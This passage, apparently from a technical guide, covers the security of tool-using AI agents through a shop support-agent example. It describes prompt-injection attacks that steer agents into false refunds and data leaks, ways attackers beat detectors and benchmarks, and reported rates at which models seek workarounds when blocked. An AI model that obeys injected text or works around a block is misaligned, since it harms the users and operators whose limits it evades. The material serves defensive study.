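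ProbeID also cannot detect a harmful side effect that leaves the answers unchanged. A mail tool that secretly copied each message, as `postmark-mcp` did, could still return the usual confirmation. Real requests to `issue_refund` would pay out money, so tests would have to use the payment company's test mode, which may not behave exactly like the live service.

### Lockfiles in use, and late security fixes

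Lockfiles for agents are new, and there is little evidence on how developers use them. Microsoft's Agent Package Manager installs skills and other agent files from a list that developers write. Its lockfile records each package's exact version, its installed files and, where possible, a hash of their contents.

*Early Adoption, Use, and Maintenance of the Agent Package Manager* (Lapprakobkit, Tokumasu and colleagues, 2026) studied 126 public software projects that used the package manager in June 2026. Only 14 of them (11.1%) listed any MCP servers. In 78 projects (61.9%), developers also maintained some agent files by hand, so the lockfile covered only part of what steered the agent. The study included only projects that had already adopted the package manager, so it cannot show what share of all projects use lockfiles.

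Developers rarely revised their package lists. About 84% of the lists had three commits or fewer. Among the 31 lists with more, 87% had gained packages, but only 52% had a changed version or reference. This suggests that pinned versions may grow old, but the evidence is weak because developers can update a lockfile without editing the list, and many of the projects had adopted the program only recently.

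Pinning a package to an old version can be dangerous because it blocks security fixes as well as malicious updates. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes a critical flaw, CVE-2025-6514, in the client-side package `mcp-remote`. The flaw let a malicious server run commands on the user's machine, and it affected hundreds of thousands of developers' installations. A project that pinned a vulnerable version would have stayed vulnerable until someone changed the pin, although pinning would have kept out the harmful update to `postmark-mcp`.

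The provider of a remote service can fix a flaw for all customers at once, but the shop cannot stay on an older version if it distrusts the new one.

For installed packages, developers can shorten the delay by subscribing to security notices and reviewing urgent fixes first. Reviews also go faster when reviewers can see exactly what changed. Kraishan recommends that the registry store the tool definitions for each version and publish machine-readable comparisons. Until it does, developers should save the full text of every definition they approve, because a hash shows that a definition has changed but not which words changed.

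## Why unchanged instructions do not guarantee unchanged behaviour

Suppose the shop has pinned all four tools and locked every file its agent loads. The system prompt in December is then identical to the one that reviewers approved in June. The agent may still handle the same complaint differently, because the prompt is only one of the things that determine its next step. Let s be the system prompt, d the tool descriptions, m the agent's memory and c the conversation so far. A model with weights θ (the numbers that training sets) produces an output y with probability

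*P(y | s, d, m, c; θ)*

Freezing the prompt fixes s, and pinning the definitions fixes d. Memory, conversation and weights can still change, and a change in any of them can cause behaviour drift, meaning that the agent acts differently under the same instructions. Even with all five fixed, the output can vary, because the software that runs the model usually picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities. Partly for this reason, *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues, 2025) describes agents as fundamentally harder to test than ordinary software. If the support agent refuses a false claim once in a test, it will probably refuse it again, but the shop can't be sure.

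### Long sessions and lost instructions

The conversation grows with every step, so the system prompt makes up a smaller and smaller share of the input. A 1,000-token prompt is 20% of a 5,000-token input but 0.5% of a 200,000-token one. Nothing in the design keeps the prompt's influence constant as its share falls, though the influence need not shrink in proportion, because models don't weigh passages by their length. Earlier decisions also stay in the input. After an agent approves thirty refunds in a row, its input contains thirty examples of approval, which may make it more likely to approve the next refund.

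A frozen prompt does not prevent this. A fixed limit on session length reduces it, and the shop could go further and start a new session for every ticket.

Instructions can also be lost when the harness summarises a long conversation. The system prompt survives because the harness adds it to every input, but instructions that a staff member gave during the session may not. Suppose someone tells the agent at nine o'clock not to refund order 5512 until the warehouse has called back. By noon the harness has summarised the morning, and the summary lists the tickets but leaves out the instruction. A customer asks about order 5512, the model proposes a refund, and the policy gate accepts it because the amount is below €100.

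Developers can prevent this particular mistake by letting staff enter a hold in the harness's records, where no summary can remove it. The gate then blocks the refund whether or not the hold is still in the model's context. But developers have to build this check in advance, and they won't foresee every instruction a colleague might give.

### Preferences that leak into tool calls

An attacker can poison an agent's memory, but true and harmless memories can also change what it does. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested whether memories of a user's private habits affect professional tool calls. In one of their examples, the agent remembers that the user skims novels. When it later merges a large product catalogue, it chooses "quick" validation where "comprehensive" was appropriate. They call this memory-induced tool-drift, although only the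 values in the call change, not the tool.

Their benchmark has 105 scenarios: three for each combination of five traits, such as impatience or thrift, and seven fields, such as healthcare or finance. Each scenario has one tool with some critical arguments, for which certain valid values are worse for the job. The model makes the call under three conditions:

1. It has no memories. This call supplies the reference values.
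2. It has neutral memories of everyday life.
3. It has five or six memories that reveal the trait, all from the user's private life.

The degradation rate r is the share of critical arguments that change from the reference value to a worse one, averaged over five trials. The drift is *r(biased) − r(neutral)*, so it excludes any effect of having memories at all.

All eight models drifted, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The degradation rate ranged across models from 0.38 to 0.83 with biased memories, compared with 0.05 to 0.12 with neutral ones. These are worst-case figures, because a language model had rewritten each scenario over up to four attempts to maximise drift in GPT-5.2. They indicate how susceptible models are, not how often real users encounter drift. Some of the effect also came from vocabulary shared by the memories and the tool. Swapping memories between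 scenarios to remove this overlap reduced drift from 0.43 to 0.18 for GPT-5.4, but only from 0.74 to 0.63 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Real tools have arguments of this kind too. Dabas and colleagues scanned 6,062 tools on public MCP servers and flagged 608 as susceptible. They then tried to cause drift in samples of 50 flagged and 50 unflagged tools, and succeeded with 42 of the flagged tools and 3 of the unflagged ones. In one case, memories of a relaxed attitude to risk led the model to make a software project public even though it contained code subject to health-privacy law.

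Telling GPT-5.4 to ignore irrelevant memories lowered its degradation rate from 0.50 to 0.33, still far above the neutral rate of 0.07. A separate filter removed every biased memory from the benchmark, where private and professional matters are easy to tell apart. On 50 harder cases, it kept only 61% of the relevant memories and let through 10% of the irrelevant ones.

An experiment on the open model Llama 3.3 70B suggests why advice in the prompt is a weak remedy. The biased memories shifted the model's internal activity in the same direction as an explicit instruction to be hasty or careless. Pushing the activity back restored the correct value in 49 of the 66 calls that had drifted. The memories thus act somewhat like extra instructions that no reviewer has approved.

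Freezing the agent's memory stops new preferences from accumulating. A schema check won't catch the worse argument values, because they are valid. Developers can instead set an argument in the tool's code, so that the model can't choose it. For example, if `issue_refund` had an argument for a "quick" or "full" fraud check, the shop could always set it to "full".

### A new model behind the same name

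If a provider hosts the model, the shop may get a different model even when its requests use the same version name. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that its comparison scores for earlier models may come from later versions of those models, and may differ from the scores published at launch.

The same document gives an idea of how much the model matters when the instructions stay the same. OpenAI placed several models in simulated workplaces with email, web browsers and sales software. Ambiguous requests and complicated permissions made mistakes likely, although every task had a safe solution. Each model worked with and without a written confirmation policy, which told it when to stop and ask the user, for instance before a purchase. These are the rates of bad outcomes for two of the models:

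| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, without → with policy | GPT-6 Astra, without → with policy |
|---|---|---|
| Any bad outcome | 18.8% → 8.0% | 3.4% → 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% → 7.4% | 6.8% → 4.3% |
| Data sent where it should not go | 14.1% → 8.8% | 4.3% → 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message to outsiders | 12.9% → 8.4% | 1.7% → 1.4% |

This also indicates what instructions can achieve without enforcement. For Sol, the policy more than halved the overall rate and prevented about four in five unauthorised transactions, a large effect for text alone, but one transaction in fourteen was still unauthorised. The policy changed little for Astra, which made far fewer mistakes to begin with. A team that had measured the policy's benefit on Sol would have greatly overestimated its benefit for Astra. OpenAI also trains Astra to follow such a policy, so a shop's own wording might have less effect.

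Models also differ in how they react to being blocked. In a test where the model met a barrier such as an "access denied" error, Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, and Astra in 19%. The stakes were mostly low, but an agent that looks for workarounds will find any gap in its restrictions sooner.

Providers expect developers to adjust their instructions when they change models. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* states that the model behaves differently from earlier ones in several ways and covers instructions written for those earlier models.

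A build-time freeze can prevent model changes more completely than it can prevent the other causes of drift. An organisation that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can check the file's hash, as it would for a tool. It can't do this with a hosted model, and providers eventually retire old versions. Staying on an old model also means missing improvements in resistance to injection, which have been large. A sensible compromise is to rerun past tickets on the new version and compare the calls it proposes before switching.

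### Training models to rank instructions

Providers train models to follow a ranking of message roles, from system down to user. Text in a tool result, such as a ticket, should have no authority.

In training, the model receives conversations in which messages of different rank conflict. For example, the system message might forbid revealing a password that the user then asks for. A grader checks whether the answer obeyed the higher-ranked message, and training adjusts the weights to make such answers more likely. A model could score well on these examples by refusing everything, so training must also penalise needless refusals.

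OpenAI published results for a version of GPT-5 Mini trained in this way. Its score rose from 0.84 to 0.95 on conflicts between system and user messages, and from 0.83 to 0.95 on conflicts between developer and user messages. It stayed at 0.86 on conflicts between system and developer messages. On one test of needless refusals, the model's score improved from 0.79 to 1.00, while a measure of how much people liked its answers fell from 0.46 to 0.40.

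The ranking is only useful if the harness labels text correctly. If the shop's harness pasted the ticket into the staff member's message, the model could easily treat the customer's words as the staff member's.

Injections in data are harder to resist than direct ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives failure rates for GPT-5.6 Sol of about 0.05% for direct attacks and 3.77% for indirect ones. One likely reason is that the agent has to take the order number and the complaint from a ticket while ignoring any instruction in it, and a complaint is itself a request.

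### How well current models resist

In October 2025, researchers who tested published defences reported that attackers could defeat most of them by adapting to each one. Providers have since used adaptive attackers in training. OpenAI built GPT-Red, a model that searches for successful injections, and trains new models against it. In OpenAI's comparison on GPT-5.1, GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of scenarios, while human testers found one in 13%.

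In OpenAI's tests with GPT-Red, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also resisted 99.99% of attempts to override higher-ranked instructions. These figures are averages per attempt against the kind of attacker that OpenAI used in training, so they may overstate the model's resistance.

The security company Gray Swan runs an outside test that allows repeated attempts. It covers coding, tool use and agents that operate a computer's screen. The figures for Claude Opus 5 and its predecessor come from Anthropic's system card of July 2026, by way of The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*:

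| Model | Attacks that succeeded within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |

The two companies' results are only roughly comparable because their models may have run with different safeguards. For Astra, Gray Swan used 1,810 selected attacks from competitions held earlier in 2026, so the attackers could not adapt them to that model. A determined attacker would probably succeed more often. Both companies have since released newer models, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared in November.

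Tests in which the attacker adapts are less common. Anthropic tested its browser agent against an attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each environment. With Claude Opus 4.5, the attack success rate was 8.0% for the model alone and 1.4% with improved safeguards around it.

The setting can matter more than the model. VentureBeat reported results for Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026. In a constrained coding environment, no attack worked in 200 attempts. When the same model operated a graphical interface, 17.8% of attacks worked at the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. Safeguards reduced the latter figure to 57.1%. The coding result alone would give a very wrong idea of how the model behaves when it operates a graphical interface.

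Adaptive attackers are also the main remaining problem in jailbreaking, where the user tries to obtain forbidden help. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with 7,826 harmful requests. Fixed methods of disguising a request almost never worked any more, and most successes came from attacks that adjusted to the model's replies.

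### Whether a robust model makes other limits unnecessary

If models keep improving, the shop might eventually drop its refund limit and let the agent decide, which would save work and help the customer with the lost €900 coat. There is some evidence for this idea, since according to The Decoder, no attack on Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in any of 129 scenarios.

A model can pass every scenario in a test and still be vulnerable to others. If the 129 scenarios were a random sample, the true share of vulnerable scenarios could still be as high as 2.3%, because at that rate the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − 0.023)^129, or about 5%. The same model sometimes failed in the Gray Swan test. ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic, who does not credit the model alone. He wrote that attack success drops to "~0" when the company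 combines the model with injection detectors and Claude Code's Auto Mode. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved.

The more basic difficulty is that an attacker can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, an attacker who makes 200 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. At Astra's average rate of 0.21%, the chance is 34% after 200 attempts and 88% after 1,000. An attacker needs about 330 attempts for an even chance against Astra, compared with 18 against Sol. That is a large improvement if attempts are expensive.

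Attackers can often make many attempts. A ticket takes almost no effort to write, though the shop can make repeated attempts harder by accepting tickets only from people with an order and limiting how many each may open. Staff may also notice a run of strange messages. An attacker who hides text on a public web page only has to do it once, since every agent that reads the page is another attempt.

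The formula can overstate the danger because real attempts are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates of 4.7% for one strong attack, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. Independent attempts would have given 38% for ten and 99% for a hundred. Some situations are probably much easier to attack than others, so further attempts on the hard ones achieve little. Suppose half of all situations are immune and attacks on the other half succeed 1% of the time. The average is again 0.5%, but 200 attempts now succeed in only 43% of situations. An attacker who learns from each failure would raise that figure, and no published rate shows which effect will be stronger for a particular shop.

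A refund limit doesn't depend on the model's resistance to injection. If 200 malicious tickets lead to one false refund on average, a €100 limit keeps the average loss from those tickets at or below €100. Without a limit, that refund could be any amount the payment system allows. No such limit covers the wording of emails, so there the shop depends much more on the model's own resistance.

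## Choosing tools or a plan before reading untrusted data

The shop's registry has to include every tool any request might need, so most requests leave some tools idle. If a staff member asks the support agent to summarise the morning's tickets, the agent needs only `read_ticket`. But `issue_refund` and `send_reply` remain available, and a malicious ticket can try to trigger either. Larger registries leave more tools idle. AgentDojo's agents have between 11 and 28 tools, depending on the setting. In *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, Shavit (2026) had a model list the tools each task required, and the average was about four.

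Developers can't remove a task's surplus tools at build time, because other tasks will need them. The harness can remove them at the start of the task, when it has the user's request but has not yet fetched any untrusted data. A language model usually selects which tools to keep. It can still choose badly, but no outsider has influenced it yet, because its input contains only text from the developers and the user. At build time, developers must write a harness that always gets this selection first and then enforces it.

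### The tool filter

Debenedetti and colleagues tested a simple version of this idea on AgentDojo in 2024, called the tool filter:

1. The harness sends the model the user's request and the tool descriptions, but no data from the tools.
2. The model lists the tools that the task requires.
3. The harness disables all the others until the task ends.
4. The agent works in its usual loop with the tools that remain.

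An injection can no longer trigger a disabled tool, but it can still influence how the agent uses the remaining tools, including what arguments it passes and how many calls it makes. During the ticket summary, an attacker could at most make the agent read other tickets or write a false summary. If the request is to deal with ticket 812, however, the model would probably select all four tools, so the filter would provide no protection.

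With GPT-4o, the filter cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 7.5%. It worked well because many of the benchmark's tasks only read data, while the attacker's goal required a tool that sends or changes something. In 17% of the security cases, the tools needed for the task were also enough to carry out the attack.

The filter fails when the agent has to read something to find out which tools it needs, as when a user asks it to do whatever an email requests. Debenedetti and colleagues also warn about sessions with several tasks, where injected text stays in the conversation and can take effect during a later task that has the tools it needs. Starting a new session for every ticket prevents this, as long as the agent's memory does not carry the text over.

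### Later measurements of the filter

Later studies agree that the filter stops most attacks but disagree about its effect on ordinary work. Shavit rescored AgentDojo's published runs on 76 of the 97 tasks. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) and *AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) compared the filter with their own defences. *VeriGrey* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) used a stronger attacker, a program that rewrites the injected text to fit the user's task and learns from failed attempts.

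| Study | Model | Attack success, without → with filter | Benign utility, without → with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit | GPT-4o | 45.7% → 6.5% | 67.1% → 69.7% |
| Bhagwatkar and colleagues | GPT-4o | 57.7% → 6.8% | 83.0% → 73.1% |
| Betser and colleagues | GPT-4o | 24.3% → 4.6% | 71.1% → 62.8% |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | 69.7% → 17.4% | 85.0% → 81.7% |

The studies did not all use the same version of the benchmark or GPT-4o, which may explain some of the disagreement. The attack figures in the last row are not comparable with the others because they give the share of the attacker's goals that VeriGrey achieved at least once in up to 100 runs per user task.

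Zhang and colleagues then added the filter to Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. They asked the agent to fix a bug and run a security scan with an outside tool that the attacker controlled. VeriGrey achieved nine of ten harmful goals, such as leaking private files, without the filter and five with it. The agent produced a patch every time, though the patch may not have fixed the bug. The test used only one bug, so these figures are rough. Some attacks can be expected to succeed despite the filter, because coding agents usually need a tool that runs commands, and that tool is enough for many attacks.

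### The action selector

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a stricter design, the action selector, in which the model never reads what a tool returns. The model reads the user's request and picks an action from a list the developers wrote. The harness runs the action and shows the result directly to the user. An action can have blanks for the model to fill in, such as the customer's name in a database query.

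Text hidden in a ticket or an order record can't affect the choice of action, because it never enters the model's input. It can still deceive the person who reads the result. The design also offers less protection when the attacker writes the request, as can happen with a public chatbot. That attacker can choose any listed action and fill in its blanks, so every action has to be safe for every user. If the model also writes a reply, the harness can first delete the request from the model's input. Then a customer who asks for a quote on a car can't use the same message to get the model to offer a discount.

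With this design, a shop employee could type "refund €40 on order 5512" and the model would select the right action. But the model could not read a complaint and decide whether the shop owes a refund, so staff would have to read every ticket themselves.

### Plan-then-execute

An agent can use what it reads without letting the text determine its actions. In plan-then-execute, the model writes a list of tool calls before it sees any untrusted data, and the harness then allows only those calls. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a user who wants to send today's schedule to their boss. The plan has two calls, one to read today's calendar entries and one to email the boss. It already includes the boss's address, but the body of the email is filled in only after the agent reads the calendar.

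An injection in the calendar can't add a tool call or change the email's recipient, but it can still alter the body, which comes from the calendar.

A plan is stricter than a tool filter because it also fixes the number and order of calls. Suppose a hijacked banking agent tries to send money to an attacker as well as pay the user's bill. A tool filter allows both payments because the task needs the payment tool, but a plan with one payment blocks the extra one. However, if the plan takes the payee's account from the bill, someone who can edit the bill can redirect the planned payment.

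*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) recommends giving the agent only the tool for its current step. If the plan is to calculate a total and then email it, the agent cannot use the email tool during the calculation. This restriction is especially useful when a second agent carries out each step in its own loop, because an injection could otherwise lead that agent to use tools meant for later steps.

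The guide notes that a fixed plan is a weakness if it turns out to be wrong, and describes agents that make a new plan after a failure. If the planner reads the tool result that caused the failure, injected text in that result can influence the new plan. The harness could instead give the planner only an error code from a fixed list.

Ticket 812 is hard to plan for because nobody knows whether the shop owes a refund until someone has read the ticket. A fixed plan must either leave out `issue_refund` and fail customers with valid complaints, or include it and refund everyone. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also describe a version in which the model writes a short program instead of a list, as the research system CaMeL does. The program for ticket 812 could refund the order's price only if the shop's own record, which the customer can't write to, shows that the courier lost the parcel. If the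 condition were instead that the complaint sounds convincing, an injection could satisfy it.

### ACE and plans written without tool descriptions

The planner in these designs usually reads the tool descriptions, which an outside provider may have written. A hostile description could therefore influence the plan before the agent has fetched any data. Li, Mallick and colleagues, in *ACE*, a paper for a security conference in February 2026, address this by keeping the descriptions away from the planner as well. Their system, Abstract-Concrete-Execute, runs third-party apps in this way:

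1. A planner reads only the user's request. It writes a short program that uses invented, general tools, such as a file reader and an email sender.
2. A second component matches each invented tool to an installed app. It works in isolation, so that a malicious app cannot change the structure of the program.
3. A checker compares the finished plan with the user's rules on which data may reach which app, and rejects any plan that breaks them.
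4. The harness runs the approved plan and keeps the apps separate from one another.

Because the whole plan exists before any app runs, the checker can follow each piece of data from its source to its destination. A policy gate in an ordinary agent loop can check only the calls proposed so far. In ACE, a malicious description can't add a step to the plan, and a malicious result can't change which app runs next. An app in the plan can still return false information, and the checker can miss a harmful data flow if the user's rules don't prohibit it.

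Fixing only the list of apps in advance gives weaker protection than fixing the plan as well. IsolateGPT, an earlier system, chooses its apps in advance but lets a model pick the next one after reading each result. Li and colleagues demonstrated three attacks on it, two through the results that apps returned and one through an app's description.

ACE blocked every attack in two benchmarks, InjecAgent and Agent Security Bench, and completed over 80% of the tasks in a separate test of ordinary tool use. The security results are weak evidence, and ACE's separation of the planner from the apps is a better reason to trust it. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found serious problems with both benchmarks and advise against using figures from either. InjecAgent doesn't measure whether the agent completes its task. Agent Security Bench gives the agent the attacker's tools even when it hasn't selected them,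 and counts any use of them as a successful attack. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues let an undefended GPT-4o choose its own tools, the attack success rate fell from 73.6% to 9.3%.

### Auditing each call against the request

A tool filter checks only tool names. Shavit tested an audit that also limits the arguments and order of tool calls. At the start of a task, a model reads the request and the full tool catalogue, then writes an "intent graph" listing the tools the task needs, any argument values the request determines, and which steps must come before others. Ordinary code checks each later call against this graph in about six microseconds.

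In one AgentDojo task, the user asks who else is coming to a networking event and wants their email addresses. The graph contains only calendar and contact lookups. The event's description contains an injected instruction to email an outsider, which the undefended agent followed. The audit would have blocked the email because the graph has no tool for sending one.

Shavit compared several versions of the audit with the tool filter on the same 76 tasks:

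| Defence | How tested | Attack success | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Live runs | 45.7% | 67.1% |
| Tool filter | Live runs | 6.5% | 69.7% |
| Audit, list of tools only | Replay | 9.6% | 60.1% |
| Audit, tools and arguments, with private lookups exempt | Replay | 4.3% | 48.7–61.4% |
| Full audit | Replay | 2.0% | 41.7–49.1% |

A task counts as failed in the lower utility figures if the audit flagged any of its calls as suspicious, and in the higher figures only if the audit blocked a call.

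Shavit does not conclude that the audit is better than the tool filter, because live runs and replays measure different things. In a live run, the agent knows which tools it has and can adapt. A replay only checks which calls in the record of an old run the audit would have stopped. This overstates security, since a real agent might find another route after a block, and understates utility, since a real agent might still finish the task. The difference between the tool filter and the audit's list of tools is also small enough to be due to chance.

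Comparisons between versions of the audit are more reliable, because all versions used the same replayed runs. Rules about order gave the least protection relative to the legitimate work they blocked. Adding them to the limits on tools and arguments reduced attack success by about two percentage points, but nearly doubled the share of ordinary tasks with a blocked call, from 16.2% to 31.1%. Exempting tools that only read the user's own data reduced the number of legitimate calls blocked and had no measurable effect on harmful ones. Exempting the tool that fetches web pages raised attack success from 2.0% to 5.8%, because a web address can carry data out.

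Many of the blocked tasks failed because the model had planned too narrowly. In about 15% of ordinary runs, the agent needed a tool that the graph left out. Shavit had a second model review the flagged calls without seeing any tool results. That model allowed 23 of the 73 legitimate calls and one of the 238 malicious ones, an email search that could do no harm without a further call.

All these results come from a 2024 model. Shavit also tried live attacks on the newer GPT-5.2, which followed none of 20 injections even without a defence, so there was nothing for the audit to improve. Twenty runs are too few to show that the model is safe. If they were independent, seeing no successes would be compatible with a true attack success rate of up to 14%.

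### Choosing tools again at every step

When the agent can't know at the start which tools it will need, the harness can choose them again at each step. AgenTRIM (Betser et al.) divides tools into low-risk ones, which only read, and high-risk ones, which change something. The agent normally has all the low-risk tools. If it proposes only high-risk calls, the harness gives it just those tools for that step. If it proposes both kinds together, the harness delays the high-risk calls.

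A second model then approves or rejects each high-risk call. It receives a short summary of the task's progress but not the agent's reasoning. This system is more flexible than a fixed plan but offers a weaker guarantee, because an attacker might influence the second model through text injected into the tool results that the summary draws on.

On AgentDojo, AgenTRIM reduced attack success from 24.3% to 2.3% and raised benign utility from 71.1% to 77.1%. Tasks took about 1.8 times as long and cost twice as much. Most of the attacks that still succeeded made the agent visit a particular web page, which worked about half the time. AgenTRIM classifies fetching a page as low-risk, so no model reviews the call. Treating every tool as high-risk would close the gap, but Betser and colleagues found that the agent then completed far fewer tasks.

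### Generated attacks and open-ended requests

Most of these figures come from tests that used fixed injected text written by researchers. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead used a language model to improve the text over six rounds for each attacker goal. The model's only feedback was how often each version succeeded, and it was not told which defence was in use.

They tested ten defences, though not the tool filter. Those that look for suspicious text often did much worse against generated attacks than against fixed ones. PIGuard, a program trained to recognise injections, stopped all the fixed attacks on GPT-4o-mini but let 28.0% of the generated ones succeed. Defences that restrict the agent's actions weakened less. With DRIFT, which limits tool calls to a plan based on the request, 2.6% of fixed attacks and 6.4% of generated ones succeeded on the same model.

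This difference makes sense, because better wording can't restore a tool the harness has disabled and can only help where the permitted tools are enough for the attack. The tool filter probably behaves similarly, and VeriGrey's 17.4% against it is close to the 17% of AgentDojo cases in which the task and the attack need the same tools. The match may be a coincidence, since Zhang and colleagues used a newer model and only a third of the tasks.

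Ma and colleagues also sorted AgentDojo's tasks by how much the user leaves open:

| Kind of request | Example |
|---|---|
| Fully specified | Change my address to the one given here |
| Details left open | Pay the bill in this file |
| Action left open | Do everything on the to-do list at this web address |

Requests that left the action open were the most dangerous. Without a defence, fixed attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 87.5% of these cases, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for the other two kinds of request. A malicious entry on a to-do list doesn't have to look like an injection, because the user has asked the agent to follow the list.

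Attack success stayed at or below 11% for every kind of request with three defences that restrict actions, including DRIFT and Progent. But on many of the open requests, DRIFT and Progent permitted only tools that read data. This blocked the attacker's action, and it would also have blocked any change that the user's own list called for.

Some defences greatly reduced how many ordinary tasks the agents completed. With DRIFT, Claude Haiku 4.5 finished 45.6% of its tasks, down from 70.2%, while Progent lowered completion by at most seven percentage points on any model. CaMeL gave the best protection overall but reduced completion the most on four of the five models. The losses may be greater in practice. Ma and colleagues also used AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks, and report that simpler tests understate how often defences block legitimate work.

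The wording of a request therefore affects the shop's security. "Deal with ticket 812" doesn't specify an action, so the customer's text helps determine what the agent does. "Check whether the parcel for ticket 812 is lost, and draft a reply" needs no refund tool and no permission to send anything. Staff would have to give more precise instructions, but the harness could then disable half of the agent's tools.

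### Flaws in the tests

Some of AgentDojo's attacks make the user's task impossible. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found cases where the injected text replaces information the agent needs, such as the amount on a bill it has to pay. The agent then fails even if it ignores the attacker, so the benchmark understates utility under attack. Some scoring rules are also too strict. In one task, the agent has to send a colleague a summary. An agent that sends the right summary and one extra message fails, because the benchmark requires exactly one new message in the colleague's inbox.

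With no defence, correcting these problems raised GPT-4o's utility under attack from 60.9% to 72.2%. The strict scoring rules can also lower benign utility, since an agent may have a good reason to send an extra message when there is no attack.

A perfect score may also reflect weak attacks. Bhagwatkar and colleagues built a defence in which a model rewrites every tool result to remove injections. On the original benchmark, no attack on GPT-4o succeeded. They then used a series of stronger attacks that adapted to the defence, and 30% succeeded in the Slack setting.

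Counting blocked calls instead of checking what reached the outside world can also mislead researchers. In *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, Singh and Srinivasa (2026) tested combinations of defences on a coding agent and inspected the resulting files and messages. Some tasks required the agent to upload a status report to an approved service. A sandbox without network access prevented all the harm they measured, but the agent completed only 6 of 8 ordinary runs in one set of tests and 12 of 24 in another.

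To restore the uploads, they added a program outside the sandbox that sends requests to approved addresses. The program checked only the destination, so it sent the reports along with secrets that injected instructions had told the agent to include. A tool filter or a plan that allowed the upload would have the same gap if nothing limited the report's contents.

Singh and Srinivasa then blocked any message that contained a complete line from the file of secrets. All ordinary uploads still worked, but two attacks got through by sending only part of a line. In a separate set of runs, the researchers' detector missed three leaks, which they found later by decoding the messages. They tested only one model on a small set of tasks they wrote themselves, so the study shows that these failures can happen but not how common they are.

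In a further test, a stricter rule that accepted only one exact form of the report stopped both attacks, but it also rejected two harmless reports with different formatting. A version that ignored formatting let both harmless reports through and still stopped both attacks. This approach suits a status report, which has only a few valid forms. It would be much harder to apply to the support agent's emails, which have to answer whatever a customer asks.

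## Misuse of tools the agent is allowed to use

Even when an agent is given only the tools each task needs, an attacker can still misuse those tools, and in 17% of AgentDojo's cases they were enough for the attack. Credentials have a similar limit, because a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions anyone has authorised there (OpenAI, *Agent security in the enterprise*, 2026).

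With a fixed registry, the support agent can still do harm in three ways:

- It can call a permitted tool with the wrong arguments. For example, a ticket leads it to refund €90 for an order that arrived intact.
- It can combine permitted tools harmfully. It looks up another customer's order and then sends a reply to the attacker, though neither call would do harm without the other.
- It can leak data through an ordinary output. Its closing report to the staff member might contain a link with order data in the address, so that opening the link passes the data to an outsider.

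A constant limit on amounts caps the loss from wrong refunds, but it has no effect on leaks.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Developers can find some dangerous combinations of tools before release by listing what the agent's tools make possible. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. The support agent has all three, through `look_up_order`, `read_ticket` and `send_reply`. Removing any one of these capabilities would prevent this kind of theft.

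Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea to actions such as refunds. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties within a session:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It changes state or communicates externally.

According to Blockchain.News' *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security*, an agent that needs all three should work under supervision, for instance with a person approving its actions. The shop could comply by letting the agent read tickets and draft replies while staff send the emails and issue the refunds.

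Both checks are quick, but they count capabilities and don't cover where data can go. Suppose the shop limits `look_up_order` to the orders of the customer who opened the ticket, and `send_reply` to that customer's registered address. The agent can then email order data only to the customer it belongs to, but it still has all three properties and fails the check.

An agent with only two properties can also do harm. If the support agent could read tickets and send replies but had no access to orders, a malicious ticket could still make it send an abusive email. A diagram of the rule in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) labels every pair of properties "Safe", which overstates their safety. The rule also covers only one session, which is a weakness because an agent with memory can carry injected text into a later session with different tools.

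Developers can also overlook some of the ways an agent can send data out. EchoLeak was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a company's emails and documents, and Microsoft fixed it in 2025. *AgentArmor* (Wang, Liu et al., 2025) describes how an attacker could email a user hidden instructions that made the assistant send private data to the attacker's server, without the user clicking anything. The attack relied partly on Markdown, the markup that formats a chatbot's answers, so a developer who had looked only for tools that send messages could have missed it.

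### Rules about where a value came from

An attacker's account number looks like any other, so a policy gate cannot recognise it by its form. The gate can check its provenance, meaning where the number came from. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, built a gate that enforces three rules on AgentDojo's banking tasks:

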